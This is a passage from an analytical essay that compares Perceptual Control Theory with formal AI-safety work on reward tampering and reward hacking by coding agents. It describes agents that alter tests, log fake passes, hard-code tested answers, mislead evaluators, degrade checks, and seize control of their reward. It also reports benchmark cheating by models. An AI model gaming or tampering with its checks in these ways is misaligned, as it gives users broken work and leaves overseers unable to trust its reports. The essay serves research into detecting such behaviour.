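In their example of input tampering, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and can withhold the reward if the agent has used the tape. In its simplest form, this would usually be no easier than programming the right behaviour directly. The other remedy, Hibbard's, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. It works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal its progress.

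PCT's account of a pipeline combines several problems that these analyses separate. In the equation p = x + t, all the following count as t:

| What the agent does to the invoicing software | How the formal work would classify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount that a test expects | Tampering with the reward function | Judge plans by the present tests |
| Writes "40 passed" in the log without running the tests | Tampering with the input | Base the reward on a model of the software's state |
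| Returns the right answer for only the three tested amounts | Gaming a badly specified reward, without tampering | Write better tests |

Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has a reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to plan. Many pipelines lack this deterrent. With Claude Code's /goal, for example, Claude can open files that the evaluator can't, so it could mislead the evaluator without losing any information itself.

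Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. This is the same as the lamp test in the thermostat example, except that the agent is testing its own reward.

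They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results for people. The argument assumes that (1) the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, (2) it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of experiments, (3) it has no strong built-in preference for the theory its designers intended, (4) the experiment takes few resources, (5) intervening is physically possible, and (6) the agent can outcompete people who try to stop it. A coding agent that can edit its tests can easily meet (4) and (5) on a small scale. Assumption (6) is much stronger, and the argument for catastrophe needs it.

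### From gaming a check to degrading it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which workers neglect whatever their employer can't measure. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the check rewards only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the agent follows the check rather than the user's real priorities.

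Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort the agent spends on it. The check rewards one of them with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then weights the checked quality at 1 and the other at 0.5, so its best split is 80% of its effort on the checked quality and 20% on the other. The user gets about 5% less total quality than from an even split.

Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, and within the model it is, provided that the check influences the agent and leaves something out. They also claim that it grows without bound as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools create new qualities faster than developers can write checks for them. They prove that the checked share of qualities falls towards zero, but not that the harm grows as a result. In the example, if there are 100 qualities and the check still rewards only one,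 the loss falls to about 0.5%, because most of the agent's effort goes to unchecked qualities, which it weights correctly relative to one another.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents start to degrade the check itself. Extra honest work brings smaller and smaller gains, so a capable agent may eventually gain more by making its work harder to assess, for example by producing a change too convoluted for a reviewer to follow. More capability could then leave the user worse off. They say they have not proved this. Degrading the check, in their sense, does not include altering the evaluator's code, so an agent that deletes its tests falls outside the conjecture.

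### Is PCT redundant?

A lamp under a thermometer would be input tampering if the agent itself had put it there. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams distinguish the state of the world from the observation, as PCT does, and also show what an agent could gain by making the two differ. AI researchers didn't need PCT to notice the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observed that an agent can confirm the state of the world only "through imperfect perceptions". Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes.

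PCT is also less useful to designers. Powers advised protecting the sensor from everything except the effect the user wants. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, so they change what the agent is trying to achieve, a remedy with no equivalent in PCT.

PCT also doesn't predict when a system will find a way to game its check. The formal work has a similar gap, since a diagram can't show that an agent will tamper. PCT would not provide the theory of when and why reward hacking happens that *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) says the research lacks. That paper looks to criminology for hypotheses.

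### What PCT adds

PCT does not require an agent that maximises reward. Most of the formal results on tampering do, but training may not produce such agents. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Common reinforcement learning methods strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, and these need not involve any thought about reward. A model rewarded for fixing bugs might end up with the goal of fixing bugs, the goal of passing tests or neither. Turner did not rule out that a model could learn to pursue reward, but he argued that we shouldn't assume it will.

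Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a related conclusion by a different argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Training uses limited data, computing power and model size, so the trained model almost never satisfies the training objective exactly. This is true but weak, since a model could miss its objective by a harmless amount. They need further assumptions about strong optimisation to conclude that developers must limit it.

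Turner's point applies less directly to a pipeline's verdict than to a training reward, because the model sees the verdict while it works and the user has told it to get a pass. PCT naturally describes both this case and a script that retries until the tests pass. But PCT's advantage is modest, since Goodhart's law already covers selection by such a script, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker already covers an agent whose goal is a single pass.

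PCT makes a more distinctive prediction about what happens after a pass. A controller with no error acts only to keep the error at zero. A reward-maximiser can always gain a little by making its future reward more certain, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect an advanced one to keep using resources to do so. Wang and Huang likewise conjecture that spare capability goes into degrading the check. If PCT's description is right, a more capable agent that can easily do the job will finish it and stop.

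The evidence on PCT's prediction is mixed. Olds's rats kept pressing the lever for hours, and most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept investigating the scorer even though they already had flags that would have passed. The prediction also doesn't apply to a pipeline that always keeps the highest score, because no score counts as enough.

The arithmetic of the lamp gives a warning that the tampering analyses leave out. An agent with no wish to tamper can still do harm if its check is wrong, and the harm grows as it follows the check more closely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the nearest thing to a PCT account of AI agents, show why this is worth stating. They build on the older cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, and their basic feedback equation is

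correction = K × (reference − output)

where K is the gain. The equation uses the system's actual output and not a reading of it, so a faulty sensor can't appear. When they turn to coding agents, they describe test results as "objective and immediate" feedback. The first failure they warn about is an agent that ignores its tests, and their remedy is to reject any edit after a failed test unless the agent has diagnosed the failure.

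That would help if the tests were right. If one were wrong, the same rule would push the agent harder towards the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' small Qwen model moved in this direction after training. As a partial safeguard, Wang and colleagues would remind the agent of the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, because over a long run its goal can drift towards passing the immediate test.

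### Testing what a pipeline controls

To find out what a system controls, PCT's test disturbs one candidate variable at a time and sees which disturbances the system opposes. For the invoicing pipeline, the candidates are the tests' verdict and the correctness of the invoices. An experimenter would need two disturbances:

1. Damage the software without affecting the verdict, for example by making it round wrongly for an amount that no test covers.
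2. Damage the verdict without affecting the software, for example by changing one test so that it expects a wrong amount.

The specification should state the correct rounding rule and say that it overrides the tests. The possible results are:

| What the agent controls | Untested fault, all related tests pass | Correct software, one test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Leaves the fault | Changes the software or the test until it passes |
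| The invoices | Repairs the fault | Keeps the software correct and reports the bad test |
| Both | Repairs the fault | Keeps the software correct and repairs the test |

Many pipelines stop once all tests pass, so the experimenter should introduce the untested fault while an unrelated test is still failing. The agent also needs some way to notice the fault, such as a customer's complaint in the project folder. Otherwise, the agent might leave the fault alone only because it never saw it. Removing the complaint in other runs would show whether the agent had relied on it.

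The experiment also needs a comparison in which a test does catch the same fault. Suppose the agent repairs the fault in 90 of 100 runs when a test fails, but in only 15 of 100 when the complaint is the only sign. The agent can clearly make the repair, and its behavior seems to depend much more on the verdict than on the invoices. The experimenter would then try other faults and other kinds of evidence, since the agent might have overlooked the complaint.

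ImpossibleBench in effect ran the second half of this experiment, because it changed the tests and left the specification alone. GPT-5 cheated often, which looks like control of the verdict. But it cheated much less when it could ask for human help, even though asking did not produce a pass, so it may instead have been controlling whether the run ended acceptably.

Some of the other results are also ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a faulty test, it both restored the verdict and served the purpose. When a wrong test leads a model to conclude that it has misread the task, the disturbance changes both the verdict and the model's idea of the purpose, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

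ImpossibleBench has no equivalent of the first disturbance, which could distinguish an agent that controls only for the verdict from one that also controls for the outcome being checked but favors the verdict when the two conflict. ImpossibleBench's half of the experiment didn't require PCT, so the theory is hardly essential here, but it does show that the other half is missing.

### Is a model of the world also a perception?

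Hibbard's agents seem to be a counterexample to the claim that systems control only their perceptions. When his dogs are out of sight, Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their welfare rather than about seeing them happy. A coding agent might similarly care whether invoices are correct, including those that no test covers.

Proponents of PCT can reply that the belief about the dogs is also a perception. Powers's hierarchy of perceptions extends to whole systems of ideas, so it easily includes a mental model of a kitchen. They are right that nobody can act on the state of the dogs except through some estimate of it. Everitt and colleagues accept much the same limit when they say that rewards based on beliefs work only if observations can reveal progress.

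But the reply obscures the difference that matters most for tampering, which is how an agent judges its plans. Suppose an agent considers writing "40 passed" in a log. The plan succeeds if the agent judges it by the verdict it will receive, but fails if the agent judges it by what its present model predicts about the software, because the invoices will still be wrong. Both agents control a perception in the broad sense, but only the one that judges by the verdict has a reason to tamper. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this formally: an agent that values only the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, while one that values its reward signal does best by fixing that signal at its maximum.

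The basic PCT loop can't express this difference because it doesn't predict the results of its actions. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a similar comparison, in which active inference, a related theory where predictions drive action, has anticipatory aspects and PCT does not. A defender of PCT could add prediction to the loop, but then the added prediction, rather than the basic loop, would explain why one agent tampers and the other doesn't.

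If any internal state can count as a perception, the general claim that systems control their perceptions becomes very hard to refute. For example, the Hugging Face agents kept working, which seems to contradict the idea that they were controlling the verdict. A defender can reply that they were controlling their confidence that they would pass. That may be true, but someone who picks the controlled variable after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything.

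Specific claims are easier to refute. "This pipeline keeps the number of failing tests at zero" is false if an experimenter makes a test fail and the pipeline leaves it failing despite being able to make it pass. To test the claim about confidence, an experimenter could truthfully tell similar agents, before they start investigating, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they believed this and still investigated the scorer, the explanation would be wrong. If they submitted their flags and stopped, the result would fit the explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that they wanted to pass.
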